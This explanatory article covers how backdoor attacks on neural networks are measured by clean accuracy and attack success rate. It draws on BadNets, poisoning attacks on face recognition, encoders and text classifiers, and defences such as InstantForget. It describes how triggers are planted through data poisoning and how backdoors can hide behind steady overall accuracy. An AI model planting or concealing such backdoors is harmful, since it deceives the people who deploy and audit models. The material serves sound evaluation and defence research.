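# Attack success rate and clean accuracy: how neural network backdoors are scored

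## What a backdoor is and why two numbers measure it

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants, usually during training. The network handles ordinary inputs as its owner expects, but gives an output the attacker chose when an input contains a secret mark called the trigger. Researchers, who mostly study these attacks on image classifiers, score each attack with two percentages, both of which must be high for the attack to work. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the backdoored network labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger for which the network gives the attacker's output.

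### One bright pixel

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. A neural network computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. It learns to do this from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect a training set of thousands of inputs, each paired with its correct label y, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make its answers match those labels as closely as possible. The developers also hold back a test set, which they don't use in training, and count how many of its inputs the network labels correctly.

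The usual small example is MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, 0 to 9. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started from an ordinary network that reads these digits with 99.5% accuracy. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in every original image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

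T(x) is the image x with the trigger added. In this example, T changes one pixel out of 784. The attacker also picks a target class t, the label that triggered images should receive, which here is 3. To plant the backdoor, the attacker copies some training images (a 7, a 0, a 4), brightens the corner pixel of each copy, labels every copy 3, and adds the copies to the unaltered originals. This is data poisoning, and the poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered or added. If the attacker adds 600 copies to MNIST's 60,000 training images, the poison rate is 600 / 60,600, or just under 1%.

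Training tries to fit every label, because the procedure cannot distinguish correct labels from false ones. A 7 with a dark corner pixel is labelled 7, and an otherwise identical 7 with a bright one is labelled 3. The network therefore fits the data best by learning two rules, one for classifying digits and one that overrides it when the corner is bright. Gu and colleagues compare this to two networks side by side, one classifying the image and the other detecting the trigger, with a last layer that merges their outputs. An attacker cannot add that second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, and must fit both jobs into the same weights. The backdoored digit networks evidently had enough capacity for both, since Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in them that appeared only to recognise the trigger.

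Relabelled copies are the simplest way to create a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can alter training images but not their labels, and attacks that build the backdoor into the network's architecture. A trainer with full control can also set the weights by hand. All these backdoors are scored the same way, because measuring both percentages requires only the finished network and some test inputs.

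### The attacker's two goals

*BadNets* uses a threat model in which a user describes the network she wants and pays an outside trainer to produce the weights, because training takes more computing power than most firms own. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she measures the returned network's accuracy on held-out data that the trainer has never seen. She accepts the network only if its accuracy reaches a threshold, a*, which may come from her knowledge of the task, a simpler model she trained in-house, or the contract.

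A malicious trainer therefore has two goals:

- The backdoored network must score at least a* on the user's held-out data.
- On any input that carries the trigger, the network must give a different output from the one an honestly trained network would give.

The second goal covers targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the output, and untargeted ones, in which any wrong output is enough. Gu and colleagues give the attacker the same two goals when a user downloads a ready-made network and retrains it for a new task. In that case, the network must be accurate on the new task, and the backdoor must survive the retraining.

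The first goal sets a minimum accuracy. If the user requires 95% and an honestly trained network would have reached 99.5%, the attacker's network can be 4.5 percentage points less accurate and still meet the requirement. Most later work uses a stricter standard, the accuracy of a reference model trained in the same way on unpoisoned data. The second goal is defined by comparison with an honestly trained network, but the usual formula for ASR drops that comparison and counts any output of t as a success.

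*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) kept the same two goals but assumed a different attacker, such as an insider on the data collection team, who knows neither the model's architecture nor its training data and can only slip in a few images. The researchers attacked a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images. They added 57 images of faces with purple sunglasses pasted on, all labelled as one chosen person, and got an attack success rate above 90% on other faces wearing the same sunglasses. A door-entry system attacked this way would let in a stranger as the chief executive but still work normally for regular staff.

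Outsourcing is still the threat model in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the record of a US research programme on detecting backdoors. A third party builds the model and the buyer has to validate it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a case where keeping performance unchanged is not enough for an attack to succeed. The attacker publishes a benchmark with accompanying training data and hopes that developers will use it. Developers have no reason to use the data if it doesn't improve performance, so the attack counts as successful only if training on the poisoned data raises the model's benchmark score and the ASR is also high.

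### Why neither number is enough

For a network f and a test set D of inputs x with true labels y, the first metric is

clean accuracy = (number of pairs in D with f(x) = y) / (number of pairs in D)

For the second, the evaluator takes a set S of test inputs, adds the trigger to each, and counts how often the target class comes out:

ASR = (number of inputs in S with f(T(x)) = t) / (number of inputs in S)

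Suppose the backdoored digit network labels 9,940 of 10,000 untouched test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 99.4%. The evaluator then brightens the corner pixel on 500 test images, and the network answers 3 for 490 of them, so its ASR is 98%. The second formula does not use the true label y, and authors disagree about whether images that really are 3s belong in S. In all-to-all attacks, the target t depends on the true class, so it varies between inputs.

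A network that outputs 3 for every input has an ASR of 100%. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, its clean accuracy is 10%, because it gets only the 3s right, and no user would accept it. It also has no backdoor in any useful sense, because the trigger doesn't change its output.

Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative learning, where many users contribute data to one classifier. Poisoning 10% of the training data could make the classifier mislabel a target class with a 99% success rate. Gu and colleagues judged that a validation set would expose the damage and that such a model was unlikely to reach production. NIST similarly notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches availability poisoning, which aims to degrade a model's performance overall.

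An untouched network fails the other way. It keeps its 99.5% clean accuracy but calls a triggered 7 a 3 only when it would have made that mistake anyway, so the attacker has gained nothing. A user who looks only at clean accuracy cannot tell this network from a backdoored one. NIST's dataset for the first round of TrojAI, *image-classification-jun2020*, illustrates this on a large scale. It holds 1,000 networks that recognise invented traffic signs. All of them exceed 99% accuracy, and half were meant to carry a trigger. NIST later reported that a software bug had left four of that half without one. A test on clean images could not have exposed the error, because the networks all exceeded 99% accuracy with or without a trigger.

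If a badly trained network often mistakes one class for another, an investigator may take those errors for a backdoor. This was a persistent source of false alarms in TrojAI, and the evaluators trained their networks to high accuracy partly to limit it. When a network's clean accuracy is poor, a fairly high ASR may likewise reflect ordinary errors rather than a backdoor.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) formalizes the double requirement. It measures the poisoned model's error on clean inputs and on triggered inputs, where the target label counts as correct. The attack is successful only if the larger of the two errors is of no greater order than an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs, so a good result on triggered inputs cannot make up for a poor one on clean inputs. Experimental papers usually report the two measures separately instead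 of combining them this way.

### How the two rates got their names

*BadNets* reports both measures as error rates and uses neither modern name. For the digit networks, Gu and colleagues measured classification error on clean images and on triggered images, and they scored the triggered images against the poisoned labels. If the attacker wanted 7s read as 3s, a network that called a triggered 7 a 3 made no error, so a low figure meant that the attack had worked. The researchers tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the ordinary network's, so clean accuracy barely fell. The highest error on triggered images was 0.09%, for 1s that the attacker wanted read as 5s, so every attack had an ASR of at least 99.91%.

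The same paper scores its traffic-sign experiments differently. In one attack, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and success was the share of triggered stop signs that the backdoored network classified as speed-limit signs, which was 90.3%. The network's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the ordinary network. Another attack made the network assign triggered signs to a random wrong class. Gu and colleagues scored this one by accuracy against the true labels, where a low figure means success, and it fell to 1.3%. All three numbers (0.09%, 90.3% and 1.3%) come from successful attacks, so readers need to know which labels each was measured against.

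The names now in use come from Chen and colleagues, who published in the same year. They defined attack success rate as "the percentage of backdoor instances classified as the target label", where a backdoor instance is an input made with the trigger. They called accuracy on test data without the trigger standard test accuracy, and wanted it to be close to that of a model trained on unpoisoned data. Because face recognition is used to control access to doors and accounts, they accepted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, and otherwise recorded the answer as "not sure". Their third metric was the success rate with a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses, which should be 0%. The two standard metrics leave this check out, so a backdoor that almost any pair of glasses triggers can score as well as one that only a single pair triggers.

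Within a year, two of the three *BadNets* authors had switched to success rates. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt three published attacks to test defences and reported a clean accuracy and a "backdoor success rate" for each. The face recognition attack had a clean accuracy of 97.8% and a success rate of 100%, while an attack on a network that recognises spoken digits had 99% and 77%. Clean accuracy alone would not have shown that the second attack failed more often.

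Names still vary, more for clean accuracy than for ASR. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) calls clean accuracy CACC, while *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls it "clean data accuracy". *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) uses "clean test accuracy" and "poison test accuracy". The latter is an ASR because it measures accuracy against the attacker's label. "Benign accuracy" is the easiest term to misread. Many papers use it for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs, but *CatBack* (2025) uses it for the accuracy of the clean comparison model. Copying that figure into a table of attack results would make the attack appear to have no effect on clean accuracy.

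A bigger problem than naming is that papers often omit one of the two numbers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers that propose defences against backdoors. At AI conferences, about 65% of the defences were reported with an ASR but only about 48% with a clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Part of the gap may be harmless, since a defence that only flags suspicious models does not change their accuracy. But leaving out clean accuracy is a serious omission for a defence that alters the network, because a network so badly damaged that it never outputs t also has an ASR of zero.

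## Clean accuracy: how it is computed and what it is compared with

Clean accuracy is the ordinary test accuracy of a backdoored model f, the fraction of pairs (x, y) in the untriggered test set D for which f(x) = y. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) defines it as the probability that the network correctly labels an input drawn at random from clean data. A test set only estimates that probability, so the figure has some sampling error.

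The count includes images from the target class. The owner wants an untriggered 3 classified as a 3 even if 3 is the attacker's target, so the evaluator has no reason to leave it out. The same paper's ASR formula excludes inputs from the target class, so the paper's clean accuracy and ASR are computed on different sets of images.

Some papers apply a stricter rule for what counts as correct. Chen and colleagues applied their 0.85 probability threshold to ordinary test images as well as triggered ones, so their accuracies cannot be higher than the plain formula would give.

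### The reference model

A clean accuracy of 89% would be a bad failure on MNIST, where an ordinary network reaches 99.5%. On the *BadNets* traffic signs it is close to the ordinary network's 90.0%. Evaluators therefore train a reference model on unpoisoned data, run it on the same test set and subtract:

clean accuracy drop = reference model's clean accuracy − backdoored model's clean accuracy

The drop in clean accuracy, measured in percentage points, isolates the backdoor's effect only if the clean and backdoored models differ in nothing else. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* therefore uses one training recipe for every run. Its experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes. The FLIP attack changes the labels of 1,500 training images without changing any pixels. A network trained on the correct labels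 scored 92.57%, and networks trained on the altered labels averaged 89.47% over three runs. The drop is 3.10 points, or about 310 more mistakes on the test set. FLIP's original paper reported 92.38% and 89.87% for the same configuration, a drop of 2.51 points. The drops differed by 0.59 points even though both teams followed the same recipe, so a difference of a few tenths between two attacks is weak evidence that one lowers clean accuracy less.

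The backdoored model and the clean model it is compared with must also have the same architecture. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested attacks on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. Two earlier attacks, EBA-C and ECGBA, severely reduced clean accuracy on standard architectures, but generally reduced it less on two architectures designed to resist attacks.

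A poisoned model's clean accuracy should be compared with a clean model's, even when it is also compared with that of other attacks. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, used a language model to work trigger words into sentences. They judge an attack harmless if the poisoned model is about as accurate as a clean one, but their table of clean accuracies lists only attacks. On film reviews, theirs scored 0.908 and five others scored between 0.904 and 0.913. These figures suggest that the new attack lowers accuracy about as much as the older ones, but the size of the drop can't be calculated without a clean model's score.

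Authors also disagree on how large a drop in clean accuracy is acceptable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) requires, in its definition of a backdoor, that the drop not exceed a small constant c, which should be low enough to go unnoticed in the model's intended use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* sets a limit for the defender, who removes parts of the network to try to remove the backdoor and stops once clean accuracy has fallen by more than 5%. Chen and colleagues asked for accuracy above 95%, regardless of the drop. In one of their attacks, which blended a faint Hello Kitty picture into 1,154 faces, the poisoned model met this requirement with 95.59%, although it scored 2.24 points below the unpoisoned model's 97.83%.

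### Drops near zero and below it

The early attacks lowered clean accuracy very little. In the single-target MNIST attacks by Gu and colleagues, clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, or 17 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images. In some cases the backdoored network was more accurate than the ordinary one, by 0.05 points, or 5 images.

Chen and colleagues got similar results on faces. In their input-instance attack, the trigger is one particular photograph rather than an accessory. The attacker adds five slightly noisy copies of it to the training set, all labelled as the target person. Over ten repetitions, the poisoned models' clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned model. Clean accuracy therefore fell by at most 0.33 points, and the best poisoned model beat the unpoisoned one by two or three of the 12,830 test images (ten for each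 of 1,283 people).

A negative drop this small can be due to chance. Two training runs rarely produce identical networks, even on the same data, so when the backdoor barely reduces clean accuracy, the measured drop can be positive or negative.

*BadEncoder* (2021) reports a negative drop, meaning a rise in accuracy, that is too large to dismiss in this way. Its attack puts the backdoor in an image encoder, a pre-trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Users train their own classifiers on those numbers. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a classifier built on the clean encoder scored 58.50% and one built on a backdoored encoder scored 68.93%, a drop of −10.43 points. All six SVHN comparisons showed a gain of at least 8.5 points.

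The researchers suspect that the attack improved the encoder's features for SVHN, a noisy dataset in which distracting digits often appear beside the one to be read. The attacker makes the backdoored encoder by training the clean one for another 200 epochs (passes through the data), so the two encoders differ in amount of training as well as in the backdoor. When SVHN was the attacker's target task, accuracy was 62.32% if the extra training used 10,000 images and 69.32% if it used 50,000, which is consistent with the training itself having helped. A better reference would be the clean encoder after 200 more epochs without the trigger. Without that comparison, the gain on SVHN could hide a loss of accuracy caused by the backdoor.

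### What an average hides

Overall clean accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by the number of test images in the class. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, write the change between two models as

overall change = Σ w_c × R_c

where w_c is the share of test images that belong to class c and R_c is the change in accuracy on that class. Very different sets of class changes can give the same total. A loss of 30 points in one of ten equal classes lowers the total by 3 points, and in one of 100 equal classes by 0.3. A gain elsewhere can cancel it entirely.

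Both effects appear in the *BadNets* traffic-sign results. The attacker wanted stop signs with a sticker read as speed-limit signs, and Gu and colleagues trained one backdoored network for each of three stickers. These are the accuracies on clean images, in per cent:

| Class | Ordinary network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limit (target) | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
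| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

With the bomb sticker, accuracy fell by 2.9 points overall and by 12.0 points on speed-limit signs. A test set with about 30% stop signs, 22.5% speed-limit signs and 47.5% warning signs would reproduce all four overall figures to within rounding. If the test set has that mix, speed-limit signs account for 0.225 × 12.0 = 2.7 of the 2.9 points. Stop signs account for another 0.4, and a small gain on warning signs offsets 0.2.

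The flower-sticker backdoor is harder to detect. Overall accuracy rose by 0.2 points, so a buyer checking only that number would see a slight improvement. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 points, but better results on warning signs offset the loss in the overall figure.

A higher overall clean accuracy can hide losses on some classes. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic sign network to read Swedish signs, its clean accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from a clean US network. The backdoored network's accuracy was higher on mandatory signs (69.0% compared with 55.3%) but lower on warning signs (63.5% compared with 68.1%) and prohibitory signs (85.8% compared with 89.7%).

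### Why the target class is at risk

In the US results, the target class lost accuracy with all three stickers. This class is a natural place to look for damage because poisoning changes which images carry its label. In the original training set, every image labelled as a speed limit shows a speed-limit sign, but after poisoning, some show a stop sign with a sticker. One possible explanation for the lost accuracy is that the network learns to treat the sticker as strong evidence for the label and relies less on the sign itself. That would lower accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, which have no sticker.

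*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a trigger and its target class are entangled inside a network. It measured how four kinds of trigger shift the network's internal features. The main direction of the shift was almost parallel to the direction that the last layer uses to score the target class, with an alignment of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 means parallel. A defence that suppresses the trigger's effect therefore risks suppressing the class as well.

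Yu's own defence edits features as each input passes through the network and leaves the weights unchanged. It flags inputs whose features lie unusually far from the clean average, with a threshold set to flag about 10% of clean inputs. It then replaces those features with the average for clean images outside the target class. If the defence flags a genuine target-class image by mistake, this replacement pushes the image towards another class.

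The defence can reduce accuracy on the target class more than it reduces overall clean accuracy. With class 0 of CIFAR-10 as the target, clean accuracy fell from 0.954 to 0.892, while target-class accuracy fell about twice as much, from 0.969 to 0.847. With class 3 as the target, clean accuracy was 0.885 and target-class accuracy dropped to 0.726. With class 1, clean accuracy was 0.891 and target-class accuracy was 0.937. These last two cases differ by only 0.006 in clean accuracy but by 0.211 in target-class accuracy. Part of that gap may have existed before the defence was applied, because class 3 is cats, which even networks trained on correct labels confuse with dogs.

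Yu treats target-class accuracy as a primary measure because a defence can reach an ASR of zero by making the model never predict the target class. With ten equally sized classes, losing one lowers clean accuracy by at most 10 points. With 100 classes, it lowers clean accuracy by at most 1 point, which many readers would accept in exchange for a repair.

Checking only the target class is not enough, however. Song and colleagues compared the accuracy of each class before and after repair across a range of attacks and defences, and found that the losses were not confined to the target class or to any fixed group of classes. In one case, they used a defence called D3 to repair a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

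Depending on how the data was poisoned, an evaluator may also have reason to check accuracy on other classes. In the version of FLIP that sends trucks to the deer class, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on pictures of trucks. That is about a quarter of the 5,000 trucks in the training set, so accuracy on trucks is as important to check as accuracy on deer. An overall drop of 3.10 points could come from a loss of 3.10 points in every class or 31 points in just one.

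Reporting accuracy for each class settles such questions, but each figure is noisier because it is based on fewer images, and a full list is unwieldy when there are 100 classes. Song and colleagues suggest supplementing the overall figure with the accuracy loss in the worst class and a measure of the losses among the worst-hit classes.

### What BA stands for

Abad and colleagues list inconsistent metric names among the obstacles to comparing defences. The abbreviation BA causes the most confusion because it can stand for different words and for accuracy on different inputs.

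Li and colleagues use BA to mean benign accuracy, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, use it to mean backdoor accuracy, which is the same as robust accuracy: the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to their true class. A successful attack leaves benign accuracy high and drives backdoor accuracy close to zero.

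*BadEncoder* expands BA a third way, as backdoored accuracy. This is the backdoored classifier's accuracy on clean images, the same measurement as Li's. But the paper uses CA for the accuracy of the classifier built on a clean encoder, while most others use it for the attacked model's accuracy. Its clean accuracy drop is therefore CA minus BA.

| Name in the paper | Model | Test inputs | Source |
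|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test accuracy | Backdoored | Clean | Chen and colleagues |
| Clean test accuracy (CTA) | Backdoored | Clean | *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* |
| Clean data accuracy (CDA) | Backdoored and reference | Clean | *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* |
| Benign accuracy (BA) | Backdoored | Clean | Li and colleagues |
| Backdoored accuracy (BA) | Backdoored | Clean | *BadEncoder* |
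| Clean accuracy (CA) | Reference | Clean | *BadEncoder* |
| Clean accuracy (CA) | Trained on poisoned data, with or without a defence | Clean | Liu and colleagues (2023) |
| Backdoor accuracy (BA) | Trained on poisoned data, with or without a defence | Triggered | Liu and colleagues (2023) |

If a paper doesn't define BA, readers can sometimes infer its meaning from the reported numbers. A model cannot assign both the true label and the target label to a triggered input from outside the target class, so robust accuracy and ASR on such inputs add up to at most 100%. If a table reports an ASR of 95% on those inputs and a BA of 92%, BA must mean accuracy on clean images.

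Changes in accuracy are also easy to misread, because papers on defences often measure them against the backdoored model before repair. Suppose that an unpoisoned model scores 92.6%, a backdoored one 89.5% and the repaired version 89.0%. The repair lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points, but the repaired model is 3.6 points below the unpoisoned one. Papers also differ in their sign conventions, as Yu's ΔAcc is positive when accuracy falls, while Song and colleagues' ΔACC is positive when it rises.

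## Attack success rate with one target class, and whether target-class inputs count

In an all-to-one attack, the attacker wants the network to assign every triggered input to a single target class t, whatever its true class. The ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that the network labels t. The evaluator needs the true labels only to decide which test inputs should get the trigger, because an image that belongs to class t should be labeled t even without an attack.

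Suppose an evaluator tests the digit network, whose trigger is a bright corner pixel and whose target is 3, on 10,000 images, 1,000 of each digit. The evaluator brightens the pixel in every image, and the network classifies 9,100 of them as 3, so the ASR is 91%. But 1,000 of those 9,100 images are genuine 3s. Another evaluator leaves out the genuine 3s, counts 8,100 successes among the remaining 9,000 images, and reports an ASR of 90% for the same network and trigger.

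The figure of 91% is an ASR over all inputs, and the figure of 90% is an ASR over non-target inputs:

ASR over all inputs = (number of test inputs with f(T(x)) = t) / (number of test inputs)

ASR over non-target inputs = (number of test inputs with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) / (number of test inputs with y ≠ t)

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, wrote the exclusion into their definition as a conditional probability. With t for their target label, it reads

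ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where (x, y) is an input and its true label drawn at random from the data. The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula gives the chance that a triggered input receives the label t, given that it does not truly belong there.

### How the two rates are related

Suppose that a test set has N inputs and that a share p of them truly belongs to the target class. Let r be the rate at which the network labels triggered target-class inputs t, and let s be the ASR over non-target inputs. The target class then contributes r·p·N predictions of t, and the other classes contribute s·(1 − p)·N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

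ASR over all inputs = p·r + (1 − p)·s

This is a weighted average of r and s. It exceeds s by p·(r − s), so the choice of denominator matters most when the target class is a large part of the test set and the attack is weak.

In practice r is usually close to 1. A triggered 3 has the shape of a 3 as well as the bright pixel, and both favour the same answer. If the network ignores the trigger, r is just its ordinary accuracy on the target class. With r = 1 and classes of equal size, the formula gives these values for the ASR over all inputs, in per cent:

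| Number of classes | Target share p | s = 0 | s = 50 | s = 90 | s = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 91.0 | 99.1 |
| 43 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 51.2 | 90.2 | 99.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 50.5 | 90.1 | 99.0 |
| 1,283 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 99.0 |

The two definitions differ by at most half a percentage point for an attack that works 99% of the time. For an attack that fails completely, they differ by 10 points with ten classes and 50 with two. An attack that succeeds half the time on a two-class task scores 75% if the evaluator counts target-class inputs, and many readers would take that for a fairly strong result.

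The bottom row of the table shows the face recognition system of Chen and colleagues, which distinguished 1,283 people. For the attacks that blend a faint picture into a face, they blended it into every image in what they call the entire benign dataset, so the triggered inputs presumably included the target person's own photographs. Leaving those photographs out would barely change the results. One of the weakest attacks, which used a random pattern at a very low strength, had an ASR of 1.83%. If the target person had an average share of the photographs, the ASR over non-target inputs was between 1.75% and 1.83%.

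That range comes from running the formula backwards. If A is the reported ASR over all inputs, then

s = (A − p·r) / (1 − p)

Papers rarely report r, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so s is between (A − p) / (1 − p) and A / (1 − p). If a paper reports A = 55% on a test set with ten equal classes, s is between 50% and 61%. The lower end is normally the better guess, because r is normally near 1.

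The share p depends on the test set, and it equals one over the number of classes only if the classes are the same size. Suppose a moderation filter sorts posts into hateful and acceptable, 90% of the test posts are acceptable, and the attacker wants triggered posts to pass as acceptable. If the filter makes no mistakes and the trigger does nothing, the ASR over all inputs is 90%. A trigger that gets half of the hateful posts through raises it to only 95%. If the attacker instead wants posts blocked as hateful, a useless trigger scores 10% and one that gets half of the acceptable posts blocked scores 55%. The ASR over non-target inputs is 0% for a useless trigger and 50% for one that works half the time, whichever label the attacker chooses.

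The ASR still depends on the test set when the target class is left out, because s is an average over the remaining classes, weighted by their size. If a trigger works on nearly every 8 but on only half of the 7s, a test set with more 7s will give a lower s.

### Why a perfect defence can seem to leave 10%

The two definitions differ most when a defence works well, because a good defence brings s close to zero. Suppose that a backdoored CIFAR-10 network sends every triggered image to the target class, and that a repair removes the backdoor completely. The ASR falls from 100% to 0% over non-target inputs, but only to about 10% over all inputs. The remaining 10% are images that belong to the target class and that the network labels correctly, though a reader may mistake them for successful attacks.

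The size of this remainder depends on the number of classes in the dataset. A network that ignores the trigger gives each input exactly one label. If an evaluator tries each class as the target in turn, the shares of inputs labelled as the target therefore add up to 100%, and their average is one divided by the number of classes, however accurate the network is. For a perfect defence, the average is 10% on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The defence would seem to work 20 times better on Tiny ImageNet, although it removed the whole backdoor in both cases.

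An ASR of 10% over all inputs can also come from either a repaired network or a ruined one. A network that picks among ten classes at random labels a tenth of all inputs as t, so its ASR is 10% too. Over non-target inputs, the repaired network's ASR is close to 0%, while the random network's is still 10%. Whichever inputs are counted, readers could identify the random network by its low clean accuracy, but only if the paper reports it.

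Counting target-class inputs can also give a defence a better score because it damages the network. Consider two repairs of the same ten-class network. Repair A removes the backdoor entirely (s = 0) and leaves the network able to recognise 95% of triggered target-class images, so its ASR over all inputs is 0.1 × 95% = 9.5%. Repair B leaves part of the backdoor (s = 3%) and damages the network so that it recognises only half of those images, so its ASR over all inputs is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 3% = 7.7%. Repair B is worse in both respects but has the lower ASR over all inputs. The ASR over non-target inputs ranks the repairs correctly, at 0% for A and 3% for B.

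### Should target-class inputs count?

The main argument for counting target-class inputs is that researchers usually define the attacker's goal over every input. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) presents an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. The backdoored network must return the target label for the warped version of any clean image, with no exception for images that already have that label. A trigger could fail on those images. For example, sunglasses might hide so much of the target person's face that the system no longer recognises her, and an ASR computed only on non-target inputs would not count that failure.

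An evaluator can also measure ASR over all inputs on unlabelled data, because it needs no true labels. This version uses the whole test set, whereas excluding target-class inputs on a balanced two-class task discards half of it and makes the estimate noisier.

However, an attacker gains nothing from a triggered input that would have received the label t anyway. The sunglasses in Chen's attack are meant to let a stranger in as someone else. If the person with access wears them and is let in, the system has worked properly, and counting this as a success credits the attacker with the system's correct answer.

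The objection is especially strong for clean-label attacks, which change no labels. Turner and colleagues tried the simplest version, adding the *BadNets* trigger only to training images that already belonged to the target class. It mostly failed, and even when they poisoned 25% of the images, attack success exceeded 50% for only one choice of target class. They explain that the network can classify such images by their content, so it is unlikely to learn the trigger. The network would still label triggered target-class test images correctly, because they look like the images it trained on. With ten balanced classes, it could therefore score about 10% over all inputs without learning a backdoor.

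Turner and colleagues' remedy was to distort the poisoned images slightly, making them harder to recognise so that the network had to rely on the trigger. The share of images from other classes that the trigger moves to class t measures whether this works. Including target-class images in the denominator dilutes that measure.

It is worth checking whether a trigger fails on target-class inputs, but the ASR over all inputs is a poor way to do it. With ten equal classes, that ASR falls by 5 points if r drops from 100% to 50% or if s drops by 5.6 points, and a reader who sees only the ASR cannot tell which happened. An evaluator who cares about both should report s as the ASR and give r separately. With unlabelled data, only the ASR over all inputs is available.

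Excluding target-class inputs does not remove every success that the trigger didn't cause, so some evaluators also exclude inputs that the network misclassifies without the trigger.

### Definitions in published papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 explicitly exclude target-class inputs from the ASR. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) define clean accuracy over all clean samples and ASR over samples with y ≠ t, as Turner and colleagues did. Their defence runs a second, trusted model that links images with text, and overrides the suspect network's answer when the trusted model gives it too little support. They report an ASR below 1% on CIFAR-10 with this defence, which under their definition means that the defended system assigns almost no triggered images from other classes to the target class. If they had counted target-class images, an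 ASR that low would also mean that the system recognised fewer than one in ten of them, since p·r alone would have to be below 1%.

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, also divide by the number of test samples whose original label is not the target label. Their choice matters more than Xu's because all three of their datasets have only two labels. Two contain positive and negative film reviews, and the third contains hateful and clean posts. Kirci and Gursoy also study clean-label attacks, which tend to have lower success rates than attacks that change labels, so many results can fall in the range where the definitions give different rates.

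Kirci and Gursoy compared ways of choosing which training texts to poison. They found that picking texts that another model gets wrong, or gets right with little confidence, generally works better than picking at random. Suppose this raises s from 40% to 60% with two classes of equal size. Over all inputs and with r = 1, the ASR would rise only from 70% to 80%, so the measured improvement would be half as large and the weaker attack would look fairly effective. In general, if r stays the same, counting target-class inputs multiplies every difference between attacks by 1 − p.

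*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) also excludes the target class from its ASR, though its clean accuracy covers every class. Three papers are too few to show what most authors do now, but they include work on images and text, and on attacks and defences.

Older papers are often less explicit. Chen and colleagues' definition, for example, leaves open whether the triggered photographs can show the target person, and their experiments differed on this. When the trigger was one particular photograph, they made sure that it did not show the target person, so target-class inputs could not enter the count. When the trigger was a blended picture, they applied it to the entire dataset. Their definition of the success rate with a wrong key explicitly counts only instances whose true label is not the target. Otherwise, the target person's own photographs would have kept that rate above zero.

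Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that compares attacks and defences under common settings, define ASR as "the prediction accuracy of poisoned samples to the target class". This wording could include or exclude target-class inputs. But they add that ASR and robust accuracy sum to at most 1, which implies that they exclude them, because the limit is guaranteed only in that case. A triggered target-class image that the network labels t counts towards both measures, because t is both the attacker's label and the true one. With ten equally sized classes, a perfect defence would have an ASR of 10% and a robust accuracy of 100% over all inputs, totalling 110%.

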